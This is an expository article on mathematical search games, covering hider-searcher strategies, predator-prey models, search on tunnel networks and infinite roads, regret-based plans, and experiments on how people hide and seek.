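A hider may only need to last until the search stops. In *Optimum Evasion Versus Systematic Search*, a RAND memorandum, Efron (1963) studied a game in which the hider chooses one of N rooms at each move and the searcher searches one. She always finds him if they choose the same room, and he wins if he survives n moves. If both can choose any room each time, the best strategy for both is to choose at random, and he survives with probability (1 − 1/N)^n.

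Efron considered a searcher who doesn't return to a room until she has searched all the others. He thought watchmen, detectives and reconnaissance crews often search this way, out of ignorance, for convenience or to cover as much ground as possible. He proved that against such a searcher, the hider should never return to a room either. With ten rooms and ten moves, the hider's chances of survival are as follows.

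| Hider's plan | Against a systematic searcher | Against a searcher who chooses at random each time |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in one room | 0 | 0.349 |
| Choose a room at random each time | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| Never return to a room | 0.368 | 0.349 |

A hider who moves between rooms has a reason to avoid going back to one where he was safe. The searcher did not search that room while he was in it, so she is less likely to have already searched it than a room he has never used, and more likely to search it next.

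The hider doesn't need to know the deadline to follow this rule. Efron proved that the rule is also best when the searcher checks several rooms at each move, and for any hider who prefers to survive longer. Searching systematically lowers her chance of success by about 2 percentage points against a hider who follows the rule, but raises it by 35 against one who stays put. It is therefore reasonable if she suspects that he won't move.

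### One search plan for every deadline

In 1981 Subelman studied a hider who stays put and a searcher whose looks may miss. Clarkson and Lin describe the payoff as the chance of detection by a deadline that both players know. The deadline changes the hider's choice in the earlier game with boxes A and B, where a look in his box finds him with probability 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B.

| Looks allowed | Hider's probability of using A | Chance of detection if he stays put | Chance of detection if he can move freely |
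|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

A hider who wants to maximise the expected search time starts by trying to make the boxes equally attractive for the first look, while a hider facing a search with a deadline makes them equally attractive for the last look. If the searcher has four looks, she can either look once in A and three times in B or look four times in B. The first look in A finds a hider there with probability 0.8, while a fourth look in B adds 0.086 to the chance of finding a hider in B. He makes these two looks equally useful by hiding in A about one time in ten. With five looks, she chooses between a second look in A and a fourth in B, so he hides in A much more often.

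The hider's best strategy depends on the deadline, but surprisingly the searcher can use the same randomised plan, due to Lin and Singham, for every deadline. In this game she opens A first with probability 1/3. If she has opened only B so far, she opens A on the second look with probability 0.42, on the third with 0.56 and on the fourth with 0.89. Once she has opened A, she opens B for the rest of the first four looks.

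This plan takes 3.27 looks on average if nobody stops the search, about 2% more than the 3.20 she can achieve by minimising the expected time. But achieving 3.20 requires her to always open B first, so she can't find a hider in A if she has time for only one look. The technical report *Robust search policies against an intelligent evader* (2015) compared the two aims and also judged the plan for every deadline more robust when all looks take the same time.

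### Predators and prey

In 2014 Gal and Casas added a chase to a game with a deadline. A predator can visit k of n places. If it visits the prey's hiding place, it always finds the prey, but catches it with probability c, which depends on the place. The game ends when the predator catches the prey, the prey escapes or the predator has made its k visits. Clémençon, Alpern and colleagues (2023) set out the solution in *Counter-intuitive prey strategies against predators with finite budget in a search game*.

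With places numbered from the safest, the prey should mix over all of them if k is less than

c_1 × (1/c_1 + 1/c_2 + … + 1/c_n),

and should always use the safest place otherwise. When it mixes, it chooses each place with probability proportional to 1/c, as in the one-look game.

For four hiding places with capture probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the threshold is 2.85 visits. Against a predator that can make one or two visits, the prey uses the places with probabilities 0.35, 0.26, 0.21 and 0.18, and the predator succeeds with probability 0.11 or 0.21 respectively. If the prey hid the same way against three visits, the predator would succeed with probability 0.32. The prey therefore always hides in the safest place, where the predator's chance is at most 0.3 even if it is certain to go there. A second visit thus leaves the prey's behaviour unchanged, while a third changes it completely.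 Clémençon and colleagues find it surprising that the prey never adopts a strategy between mixing over all the places and always using the safest one.

In later models, the search can continue after an escape. Gal, Alpern and Casas (2015) allowed the prey to hide again and the predator to start a new round of visits. They concluded that prey should hide more randomly from a more persistent predator. A 2019 extension added the risk that the prey is caught while moving to a new place.

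Clémençon and colleagues argue that no predator can search forever, because it runs out of daylight, oxygen or energy. They gave the predator a fixed total number of looks, so if it has twelve and chases the prey on the fifth, it has seven left for the next round. In each round the prey hides and stays put until the predator finds it. With two hiding places, the prey should use the safer one with these probabilities.

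| Capture probabilities | One look left | Two looks left | Three or more left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The last column depends on comparing two chases in the safer place with one in the more dangerous place. If the prey always uses the safer place, the predator can look there twice and chase it twice, catching it with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. If the prey is in the more dangerous place and the predator looks in the safer one first, the predator gets only one chase. The prey should therefore use the more dangerous place some of the time if one chase there succeeds with probability below 0.64.

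When the prey chooses randomly between the two places and the predator has plenty of looks left, the prey should use the more dangerous place more often. Finding the prey one look sooner helps the predator only if the prey then escapes, because the saved look is useful only in a later round. Escape is more likely from the safer place, so if the prey were equally likely to be in either place, the predator would always start with the safer one. To remove that preference, the prey has to use the safer place less.

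The predator should still usually begin with the place where a chase is least likely to succeed. With capture probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 and three looks left, it starts with the 0.4 place nine times in ten. If the prey is there and escapes, the predator has used only one look and can try again. If the prey is in the other place, finding it takes two looks, but the predator has a better chance of catching it.

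For three places, Clémençon and colleagues found up to 15 combinations of strategies, depending on the capture probabilities. The prey may use only the safest place, avoid only the most dangerous, or use all three and favour the most dangerous. The researchers conjecture from computer calculations that the same kinds of behaviour occur with four or more places.

They also conclude that the quality of the best refuge matters more than the number of places, though this depends on how long the predator can search. Suppose the predator has a 0.2 probability of catching prey that it finds in one place, and always catches prey that it finds anywhere else. Their formulas then give these chances of capture.

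| Places | 5 looks | 20 looks |
|---|---|---|
| One good place and 9 bad ones | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| One good place and 19 bad ones | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| One better place (capture probability 0.1) and 9 bad ones | 0.36 | 0.87 |

Adding bad hiding places helps the prey most when the search is short, because the predator can't check them all. In a long search, the prey ends up using only the good place, and the safety of that place matters more.

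The model assumes that the prey knows how many looks the predator has left, which is a strong assumption for an animal. With capture probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the prey needs this knowledge only near the end, because its best probabilities of choosing each place are the same whenever three or more looks remain. If it mistakenly keeps to those probabilities for the last two looks, it spends 60% of that time in the more dangerous place, when it should never be there.

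## Searches in which travel takes time

In every box problem so far, the searcher has moved between boxes instantly. If she had to return to base after each look, she could add the round trip to the look time, and the rule of opening the most attractive box first would still hold. The rule fails when two boxes lie along the same corridor, because going to one brings her closer to the other. A box's attractiveness then depends on which other boxes she visits, so she has to compare whole regions or routes.

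In *Mining coal or finding terrorists*, Alpern and Lidbetter (2013) solved this problem on a network of tunnels, both for coal, which is placed at random, and for a terrorist, who chooses where to hide. The searcher starts digging at an entrance. Digging is slow, but moving through a tunnel she has already dug takes no time, so she can resume digging from any point she has reached. This is called expanding search because the region she has covered only grows. The search time is the total length she has dug when she finds the target.

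*Improved Approximation Algorithms for the Expanding Search Problem* (Griesbach, Hommelsheim and colleagues, 2023) applies the same assumption to rescue teams who clear rubble from roads after a disaster. *Strategic hiding and exploration in networks* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) applies it to a computer intruder, who must work to break into each new machine but can return freely to the old ones.

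### The same tunnels for coal and for a fugitive

Suppose there are three chambers, X, Y and Z. Chamber Z is 2 hours' digging from the entrance. Digging for an hour through bare rock in another direction leads to a fork, from which X is 1 more hour's digging and Y is 2. The whole network takes 6 hours to dig. The object is in X with probability 0.3, in Y with probability 0.4 and in Z with probability 0.3. For a miner, these probabilities are each chamber's share of the coal, and the expected search time is the average time at which a tonne reaches the surface.

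The search density of a region is the probability that the object is in it, divided by the time needed to search it. The tunnel to Z has a density of 0.3/2 = 0.15. Taken alone, the route to X also has a density of 0.15 and the route to Y has 0.133, so neither is higher than Z. But X and Y share the first hour of digging, so together they have a density of 0.7/4 = 0.175, and the searcher should begin with the fork.

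Alpern and Lidbetter proved that on a tree, a network without loops, the best search begins with the densest connected region at the entrance. The searcher then treats that region as part of the entrance and finds the densest region again. Past the fork, X has a density of 0.3 and Y has 0.2, so she digs to X, then Y, then Z.

An opponent would hide only in a chamber, because she would reach him sooner anywhere else in a tunnel. At each fork he gives every branch a probability proportional to its total length, so all the branches there have the same density. This is the equal-branching-density distribution. The branch to Z is 2 hours long and the branch through the fork is 4, so he uses Z with probability 1/3. He divides the other 2/3 between X and Y in the ratio 1 to 2, which gives 2/9 and 4/9.

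| Order of chambers | Hours to X | Hours to Y | Hours to Z | Average, nature's probabilities | Average, opponent's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.00 | 4.22 |
| Y, X, Z | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4.20 | 4.22 |
| Z, X, Y | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4.20 | 4.22 |
| Z, Y, X | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4.40 | 4.22 |
| X, Z, Y | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4.20 | 4.44 |
| Y, Z, X | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4.50 | 4.33 |

The first four orders are equally good against the opponent's probabilities. These are the depth-first orders, in which she finishes a branch before she leaves it. Because the branches have equal densities, she can swap whole branches without changing her expected time, just as the order of the boxes did not matter when they were equally attractive. Leaving the fork half explored is worse, because she could now reach the remaining chamber quickly.

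The value of the game is (μ + D)/2, where μ is the total length of the network and D is the average distance from the entrance to the hider, given his hiding probabilities. Here D is 2.44 hours, so the value is 4.22 hours. In other words, she always digs the route to him and, on average, half of everything else.

If the searcher tossed a fair coin at the entrance and at the fork, she would take 4 hours on average to reach X or Z and 4.5 to reach Y, so the hider would choose Y. She therefore favours the branch whose chambers are farther away on average. At the entrance she starts towards the fork with probability 5/9, and at the fork she digs to Y first with probability 2/3. She then takes 4.22 hours on average to reach any of the three chambers.

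In Bloch and colleagues' model, the hider also builds the network. He wants his treasure close to the entry point but slow to find. If he has only enough links for a tree, one of his best networks is a single line of machines that ends in a cluster of dead ends. Adding a loop can make the search even longer.

### When she has to walk back

A person searching a cave or a building must also spend time retracing her steps. The search density of a region is then the probability that the object is there divided by the time she spends in the region, including the time it takes to get back out. Shmuel Gal solved the search game against an intelligent hider for this kind of searcher on trees in 1979, and *An Introduction to Search Games* (Lidbetter, 2022) gives short proofs.

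The searcher plans a tour that walks every tunnel and returns to the entrance, then tosses a coin to decide whether to follow it forwards or backwards. If the forward tour reaches the hider after s hours, the backward tour takes at most the length of the tour minus s. Her average search time is therefore at most half the length of the tour, wherever he hides. On a tree the shortest tour covers every tunnel twice, so half its length is μ. The hider can guarantee an average of at least μ by using the equal-branching-density distribution, so the value is μ.

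In the three-chamber network, the tour takes 12 hours. If the searcher visits X, Y and Z in that order, she reaches them after 2, 5 and 10 hours. If she makes the tour in reverse, she reaches X after 10 hours, Y after 7 and Z after 2, so the average of the two times is 6 hours for each chamber.

| | She returns through old tunnels at no cost | She walks back |
|---|---|---|
| Nature placed the object, and she uses the best order | 4.00 hours | 5.60 hours |
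| An opponent hides, and both play optimally | 4.22 hours | 6.00 hours |
| She uses the best order for nature, and an opponent knows it | 6 hours | 10 hours |

Lidbetter's lecture also gives a formula for trees in which a tunnel may take longer in one direction than the other. The value is (τ + Δ)/2, where τ is the time for a round trip of the whole tree and Δ is the average, under the hider's probabilities, of the time out to him minus the time back. If walking takes equally long both ways, Δ is zero and τ is 2μ, which gives Gal's μ. If the return takes no time, τ is μ and Δ is D, which gives the value for expanding search. A set of boxes with certain detection is also a tree, with one tunnel per box that takes the look time to enter and no time to leave, so the formula also gives the value of the box game from the earlier section.

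### Loops

Loops can save the searcher from retracing her steps. If she can tour the network by going through every tunnel exactly once, the tour has length μ and she can keep the average search time to at most μ/2. The hider can guarantee an average of at least μ/2 by hiding uniformly over the total length, because after s hours she has covered at most a fraction s/μ of it. With 6 hours of tunnel, the hider can make the search last 6 hours on average in a tree but only 3 in a single ring.

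Gal proved in 2000 that the random choice of direction is optimal on networks made of such loops joined like a tree, and on no others. A simple network where it is not optimal has three tunnels, each an hour long, between the entrance and a far room. The shortest tour takes 4 hours, so choosing its direction at random guarantees an average search time of at most 2 hours. Taking the tunnels in random order lowers this to 5/3 hours. Ljiljana Pavlović found that the best possible guarantee is (4 + ln 2)/3, or about 1.56 hours.

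The hider reaches that value by picking a tunnel at random and hiding within 0.69 hours of the far room, more often near it than far from it. Three times in four, the searcher takes the tunnels in random order. Otherwise, when she reaches the far room, she starts back along one tunnel, turns round before she has gone 0.69 hours, and takes another. If the object were equally likely to be anywhere in the tunnels, she would need 1.5 hours on average, so an intelligent hider adds only about four minutes.

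With expanding search, the opponent gains nothing on a network that stays connected when any single tunnel is closed, and the value is μ/2. For other networks, *Constant Factor Approximate Solutions for Expanding Search on General Networks* (Alpern and Lidbetter, 2016) gives a strategy that tosses a coin to choose between two searches, which explore the parts in roughly opposite orders. Its expected time is at most about 21% above the value.

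### A road with no end

A walking searcher need not finish one branch before she starts another. Alpern and Lidbetter (2019) proved in *Search and Delivery Man Problems* that when nature places the object on a tree, a depth-first search is best if, roughly speaking, the object is more likely to be far from the start than close to it along every route. If the object is probably close, she may do better to turn back early and try another direction. They cite a corridor extending one unit each way from the start, where the probability density is highest at the start and falls steadily to zero at both ends. In the best search there, she always turns back just short of each end.

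The linear search problem, which Richard Bellman and Anatole Beck posed independently in the 1960s, extends the corridor to an infinite road. The object lies somewhere to the left or right, and the searcher notices it only when she reaches it. She has to choose the distances x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on at which she turns back, alternating between left and right.

Suppose she knows the distribution and it is symmetric. Let T(x) be the probability that the object lies more than x to the right, and f(x) the density there. The trip to x₁ and back costs her 2x₁ if it fails, the trip to x₂ costs 2x₂ if both have failed, and so on. Her expected walk is

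(average distance of the object) + 2 × Σ x_i (T(x_i) + T(x_{i−1})), with x₀ = 0.

Setting the derivative with respect to x_i to zero gives

x_{i+1} = (T(x_i) + T(x_{i−1})) / f(x_i) − x_i,

so her choice of first turn fixes all the later ones.

If the object's position follows a normal distribution around the start, the searcher's best first three turns are at about 1.44, 2.63 and 3.6 standard deviations from the start. She walks 2.90 standard deviations on average to find an object that is, on average, 0.80 away. The formula for the later turns is extremely sensitive to the first one. Starting with 1.45 puts the fourth turn at 34 standard deviations, and starting with 1.43 makes it negative. A first turn near 0.46 also gives a sensible sequence of turns, but the average walk is then 3.08 standard deviations. *Search on the Brink of Chaos* (2011) treats the sequence of turns as a dynamical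 system, in which these two first turns arise from the geometry.

According to *Asymptotics of solutions to the linear search problem* (2026), no known algorithm finds the exact best turning points for every distribution, although dynamic programming can approximate them as closely as desired. The paper also shows how the best turning points grow in the long run for a wide class of distributions. For the normal distribution, the kth turning point is approximately √(2k log k) standard deviations from the start.

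### Where the 9 comes from

A hider on an infinite road can make the expected search time as long as he likes by going farther away. *Online Searching with Turn Cost* (Demaine, Fekete and Gal, 2006) explains the usual remedy, which is to divide the distance the searcher walks by the hider's distance from the start. She tries to keep this ratio low wherever he is. He must be at least some minimum distance away, say 1 km, because if he could hide right beside the start, even a short walk in the wrong direction would make the ratio enormous.

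Suppose she turns back at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 km and so on, alternating sides. The worst case for her is that he is just beyond a turning point. If he is slightly more than 8 km away on the side where she turned at 8, she misses him, walks back, goes 16 km the other way, returns, and then walks 8 km to find him. She has walked about 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) + 8 = 70 km, which is about 8.75 times his distance from her starting point. For a hider just beyond a later turn, the ratio approaches 9.

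No fixed plan can guarantee a ratio below 9. Let S_k be the sum of the searcher's first k turning distances, x_1 to x_k. She travels 2S_{k+1} + x_k to reach a hider just beyond x_k, so a guaranteed ratio of 1 + 2c requires S_{k+1} to be at most c × x_k, which is c(S_k − S_{k−1}). Let g be the growth factor S_k/S_{k−1}. The next growth factor is then at most c(1 − 1/g). If c is less than 4, this is below g by at least 2√c − c, so the growth factor keeps falling until it drops below 1. That is impossible because S_k always increases. Therefore c is at least 4 and the ratio is at least 9. Beck and Donald Newman first proved this in 1970.

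She can do better on average by randomising. She multiplies each turning distance by a fixed factor r to get the next, but chooses the scale at random so that the first turn beyond the hider is at r^U times his distance, with U uniform between 0 and 1. She also tosses a coin for the side. Half the time that turn is on his side, so she finds him on the way out, and her earlier turns add up to r^U/(r − 1) times his distance. Otherwise she must first complete that trip on the wrong side, and the sum is r times as large. Since r^U averages (r − 1)/ln r, her expected ratio is

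1 + (1 + r)/ln r,

which is lowest, at 4.59, when r is 3.59.

| Each turn is this many times the last | Average ratio with a random scale and side | Worst ratio in any single search |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.17 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 9 |
| 3 | 4.64 | 10 |
| 3.59 | 4.59 | 10.95 |

The last column also gives the guarantee for a fixed plan with the same factor, so the randomised plan with the best average can turn out worse than plain doubling. *Pure Tail Constraints for Online Problems* (2026) works out this trade-off for factors between 2 and 3.59. Doubling from a random start gives most of the benefit of randomising, and the ratio still never exceeds 9.

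The opponent can keep her from doing better than 4.59 by choosing either side with equal probability and a distance x with density εx^(−1−ε), where ε is tiny. He is then almost as likely to be between 10 and 100 km away as between 1 and 10 km, so no distance stands out as a good place to turn.

With three roads leading from the start, the best ratios rise to 14.5 for a fixed plan and 7.73 for a randomised one. The proof of the randomised result had a gap for decades because it assumed that the searcher should visit the roads in a fixed rotation, and the argument for that was in an unpublished manuscript from the 1990s. Ma and Yin (2026), in *On the Cyclic Assumption of the Cow-Path Search Algorithm*, reconstructed that argument from handwritten notes with the help of AI.

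### What remains hard to compute

When the object is placed at random and going back through tunnels already dug takes no time, the best search of a tree is easy to compute. On general networks the problem is NP-hard, and Griesbach and colleagues proved that even approximating the best search arbitrarily closely is NP-hard. Their method finds a search whose expected time is at most about 5.44 times the shortest possible.

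For a searcher who walks back, the problem is NP-hard even on trees. If the object is equally likely to be at any junction of a general network, the best guarantee is 3.59 times the optimum. *Approximation Algorithms for Discounted Graph Search with Norm Objectives* (2026) still lists this factor as the best known. The best factor on the infinite road is also 3.59, because both methods explore in rounds that grow geometrically from a random starting size.

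On a tree, the walking searcher's problem is harder against nature than against an opponent. An opponent who hides optimally makes every depth-first search equally good, so the searcher only has to toss a coin for the direction of a tour. Nature's probabilities may favour one of a vast number of routes, and the searcher has to find it. On general networks, finding an optimal strategy against an opponent is NP-hard too, as Bloch and colleagues note.

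## When the searcher does not know which kind of hider she faces

The woman in the house may not know whether she mislaid her keys or a thief hid them. Even if she is sure she mislaid them, she may have no idea where, and so have no probabilities to put into Blackwell's rule. In both cases she can use the solution of the game as a cautious plan.

### The worst prior

By the minimax theorem, the expected time that the searcher can guarantee equals her best expected time against the worst hiding distribution. That distribution may be an opponent's choice or the least favourable set of probabilities that nature could have used.

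In *A Search Game on a Hypergraph with Booby Traps*, Lidbetter and Lin (2019) apply one game to both an enemy and a software bug. In the first case, a drone collects intelligence from one of several sites and loses everything if an enemy guards that site. In the second, an operator chooses a program to run, and a program with a bug crashes the machine. In their example the options are worth 10, 10 and 1, and one of them is a trap. Choosing between the first two with equal probability guarantees an average of 5. If the bug is equally likely to be in any of the three programs, this plan earns 6.67 on average, the most any plan could earn.

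In a box game, the searcher's optimal mixed strategy gives the same result whichever box holds the object, and therefore under every prior. In the one-look game, where a look succeeds with probability 0.8 in box A and 0.4 in box B, she opens A with probability 1/3. She then finds the object with probability 4/15, whether it is always in A, never in A or in A half the time.

She gets this guarantee by randomising. Believing in the worst prior is not enough, because opening A every time is also a best response to that prior and would never find an object in B.

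### What each mistake costs

The searcher can make two mistakes in the one-look game, and they are not equally expensive.

| Her plan | Nature hides evenly | An opponent predicts her plan |
|---|---|---|
| Always open A, the best plan against even-handed nature | 0.4 | 0 |
| Open A one time in three, the best plan against an opponent | 0.267 | 0.267 |

If she treats an opponent as unbiased nature, her chance of success can fall from 4/15 to 0. If she treats nature as an opponent, it falls from 0.4 to 4/15, which is half as large a drop.

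The searcher suffers the full loss only if the hider foresees her plan, so the danger is greater for a patrol whose habits people can watch than for someone who searches once.

Defenders face the same choice when they divide a limited budget among sites at risk, a problem Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) studied in *Nature plays with dice*. If the threat is random, the defender should concentrate the money where it has the most effect. If it comes from an adversary, she should spread the money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing the money proportionally.

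### When either could be at work

Suppose that nature hid the object with probability s, choosing each box half the time, and that otherwise an opponent who can predict the searcher's plan hid it. What follows is a worked illustration with invented numbers. If she opens A with probability x, her chance of success is

s × (0.4x + 0.2(1 − x)) + (1 − s) × min(0.8x, 0.4(1 − x)).

Up to x = 1/3, her chances against nature and against the opponent both rise with x, so she should open A at least one time in three. Above 1/3, the opponent hides in B, and raising x by 0.01 adds 0.002 to her chance against nature but takes 0.004 from her chance against the opponent. Raising x therefore improves her overall chance only if nature is more than twice as likely as the opponent to have hidden the object, which means that s is above 2/3. These amounts are the same for every x above 1/3, so if s is above 2/3,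 she should always open A.

| Probability that nature hid the object | Opening A one time in three | Always opening A | How often the opponent uses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.267 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 0.67 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.267 | 0.4 | |

The last column shows the reason for the switch. The opponent wants the total probability of A, including nature's share, to be 1/3, so he uses A less as s rises. At s = 2/3, nature's share alone is 1/3. Beyond that point, the total exceeds 1/3 even if he never uses A, and A becomes the better box.

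The searcher doesn't need to know s exactly, only whether it is above the threshold. The threshold depends on how often nature uses A. If nature uses A with probability 0.7, the threshold falls to 0.48. If nature uses A with probability 1/3, the searcher never has a reason to abandon the mixture.

A failed look is also evidence about who hid the object. If s is 0.9 and the searcher opens A and finds nothing, the probability that nature placed the object falls to 0.84. This is because an opponent would have been in B and certain to go unfound, while an object placed by nature goes unfound with probability 0.6.

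### Judging a search by regret

In *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations*, Lidbetter and Lin (2017) propose that the searcher should minimise her total cost against an adversary and her regret against nature. Regret is the difference between her total cost and what it would have been if she had known where everything was.

In this model, the searcher has to find several objects, and a box may hold more than one. She pays for each look, which either finds one object or shows that the box is empty. In one example, there are five objects, and a look costs $10 in one box and $1 in the other. An opponent can make her pay at least $50 by putting all five in the $10 box. If nature put them there and she opens that box five times, she also pays $50, but her regret is zero because she could not have found them for less.

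Regret is the total price of the looks that find nothing. As in the game with one object, leaving out the successful looks does not change how she compares search orders, so the same hiding distribution makes her indifferent between them under both standards. This distribution gives each arrangement a probability proportional to the product of the prices, with a box's price counted once for each object in it. The arrangement with all five objects in the $10 box has a weight of 100,000, and the one with all five in the $1 box has a weight of 1.

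When the payoff is regret, this distribution is always optimal for the hider, and Lidbetter and Lin solved the game for any number of boxes and objects. When the payoff is total cost, they solved it only for two boxes or for equal prices. With two boxes of very different prices, the hider should first put some objects in the more expensive one. In the example, he puts four objects there and adds the fifth with probability 10/11.

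The searcher's two plans usually start with different boxes. To limit her total cost, she first opens the $10 box up to four times, and if she finds four objects, she opens it again with probability 10/11. To limit her regret, she empties the $1 box before opening the $10 box with probability 9/10. The formulas for the two plans give these average costs.

| Objects in the $10 box | Cost if she knew | Plan that limits total cost | Plan that limits regret |
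|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $50 | $50.09 | $51.00 |
| 4 | $41 | $50.09 | $42.00 |
| 3 | $32 | $42.00 | $33.00 |
| 0 | $5 | $15.00 | $6.00 |

The regret plan costs 91 cents more in the worst case and saves $8 or $9 in every other.

If each box can hold only one object, where the hider puts the objects also depends on whether he wants to raise the searcher's total cost or her regret. Suppose there are two objects and three boxes, which cost $100, $100 and $1 to open. A hider who wants to raise her total cost leaves the $1 box empty 98% of the time. A hider who wants to raise her regret never leaves it empty, because opening it in vain would cost her only $1. He puts one object there and the other in a randomly chosen $100 box, and her expected regret is $50. Lidbetter and Lin solved this version for the case where exactly one box is empty.

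Minimizing regret also gives a different answer in the one-look game. A searcher who knew which box held the object would find it with probability 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B. The plan that minimizes her worst shortfall from these probabilities opens A two times in three, twice as often as the equilibrium plan. It opens B less often because she would probably miss an object there even if she looked. Her chance of success is 0.333 if the object is equally likely to be in either box, and 0.133 against an opponent who predicts her plan.

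### A hint that may be wrong

A searcher may have a hint, such as a witness's report, without knowing how reliable it is. In *Search Games with Predictions*, Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou (2024) measure a search plan by its consistency, which is the worst expected search time if the hint is right, and its robustness, which is the worst expected search time whether the hint is right or wrong.

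For two identical drawers and looks that never miss, the two numbers add up to 3 for every plan that wastes nothing. Tossing a coin gives 1.5 and 1.5, and always starting with the drawer in the hint gives 1 and 2. With more boxes, let H be the total look time of the boxes in the hint and K the total for the others. The best plans satisfy

H × consistency + K × robustness = (H + K) × value of the game.

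The hint is more useful when it points to a quick box. With boxes that take 1 and 3 minutes, the value is 3.25 minutes. Trusting a correct hint saves 2.25 minutes if it points to the quick box but only 0.25 if it points to the slow one, and trusting a wrong hint adds 0.75 minutes in either case. By the formula, she should trust a hint completely if its chance of being right is greater than H/(H + K), the probability that an opponent would give to the hinted boxes. This threshold is 1/4 for the quick box and 3/4 for the slow one.

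When looks can miss, the searcher can't trust a hint completely. If she did, she would search the hinted box forever, even if the object were elsewhere. Instead, she first looks a few times in the hinted box and then alternates between the boxes. For two identical boxes with q = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Looks in the hinted box before she first tries the other | Expected looks if the hint is right | Expected looks if it is wrong |
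|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 6 |
| 5 | 2.06 | 8 |

Each extra look halves what she still has to gain and lengthens the search by a full look if the hint is false. The same problem arises on the infinite road. *Online Search With a Hint* (2020) points out that a searcher who trusts a false hint about the direction walks away from the object for ever. The best randomised plans of Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore favour the predicted side but keep returning to the other.

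### A hider who may want to be found

Sometimes the searcher knows that she is looking for a person but not whether he wants to be found. Alpern and Gal (2002), in *Searching for an agent who may or may not want to be found*, had in mind cases such as a missing teenager who may have run away. In their model, the target cooperates with a known probability and otherwise evades.

In *Rendezvous-Evasion Search in Two Boxes* (2005), Gal and Howard solved a small version of this problem. An agent starts in box B. With probability p he wants the searcher to find him and stays there, as she has asked. Otherwise he wants to evade her and may change boxes between looks. They turned the problem into a zero-sum game and found that the expected time to find him changes continuously with p.

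If looks never miss and an evader can move before every look, including the first, the searcher's best plan when p is at least 2/3 is to open B first. A cooperator will be there. An evader who expects this will be in A, but when she finds B empty she learns that he is evading, and she then needs two more looks on average. Her expected total is 3 − 2p looks, or 1.4 when p is 0.8. When p is below 2/3, she has to open A first some of the time, because otherwise an evader could count on being safe there.

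### Is planning for the worst too pessimistic?

Cautious plans can look absurd. Suppose two boxes take 1 and 99 minutes to search, and a search always finds the object if it is in the box. The best plan against an intelligent hider takes 99.01 minutes on average, even if the object is in the quick box. Always starting with the quick box takes 1 minute if the object is there and 100 minutes if it is not. The cautious plan is therefore about 98 minutes slower in the first case and less than a minute faster in the second.

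That trade makes sense only if she has good reason to expect an opponent. The plan that limits regret starts with the quick box 99 times in 100, and takes an average of 1.99 minutes if the object is in the quick box and 99.99 if it is in the slow one. If the boxes are identical and the object is equally likely to be in either, the cautious plan adds no time on average, so the objection applies only when the boxes differ.

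Planning for the worst case works even less well when the searcher may decline to search. In *Pandora's Box Reopened*, the economists Auster and Che (2025) consider someone who pays to open boxes that may contain a prize and knows nothing about the odds. In the worst case every box is empty, so she can protect herself by never searching. Minimizing her maximum expected regret gives a more useful answer. If there is one box, the prize is worth 10 and opening the box costs 1, she opens it with probability 0.9. Her expected regret is then 0.9 whether the box is empty or holds the prize.

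Yet regret can also discourage her from searching. Auster and Che prove that the worst case never needs more than one prize, so she again faces a single object in an unknown box. With the same prize and price and nearly identical boxes, their conditions imply that she starts searching with probability 0.75 if there are five boxes and 0.62 if there are ten. With twenty or more she doesn't start, because finding the prize would cost more on average than it is worth, even if she were certain that one of the boxes held it.

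They defend regret as a sensible rule, rather than an emotional bias, for someone who can't settle on a single prior. They also suggest remedying her reluctance with a recommendation or a clear difference in price between the boxes, either of which gives her a place to start.

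## How people and animals hide and seek

In theory, when all the boxes are equally good, both sides should choose each box equally often, but most people don't. Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller (1997), in *Naive Strategies in Competitive Games*, reported an experiment in which one student hid a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A. Another student, who knew the labels, opened one box to look for it. In equilibrium, each box gets a quarter of the choices, whatever its label, and the searcher wins 25% of the time. In the experiment, both sides favoured the A in the middle.

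| Players | First A | B | Middle A | Last A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 hiders | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| 62 searchers | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |
| 624 hiders, six versions pooled | 22% | 21% | 37% | 21% |
| 560 searchers, six versions pooled | 18% | 21% | 46% | 15% |

With these frequencies, a searcher facing a randomly chosen hider wins 32% of the time in the first experiment and 28% in the pooled data.

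The pooled figures come from *Fatal Attraction* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007), which combined six versions of the game run by Rubinstein and his colleagues. In some versions the B came third, and in others the boxes were numbered 1 to 4, with box 3 counted as the middle A. Two versions replaced the prize with a mine, which the searcher hoped to miss. People hiding a mine chose much as people searching for a prize did, so Crawford and Iriberri counted them as searchers and people searching for a mine as hiders.

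The mine versions also count against the idea that searchers succeeded because moving second makes it easier to imagine a choice already made. People trying to avoid the mine also moved second, yet by the same calculation they opened the box that held it 27% of the time.

Hiders paid for their preference. Against the pooled searchers, a hider who always used the last box would lose only 15% of the time.

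### Reasoning a few steps ahead

Rubinstein and his colleagues concluded that the players avoided the ends without thinking about their opponents. That could explain why both sides like the middle, but not why searchers like it more than hiders do.

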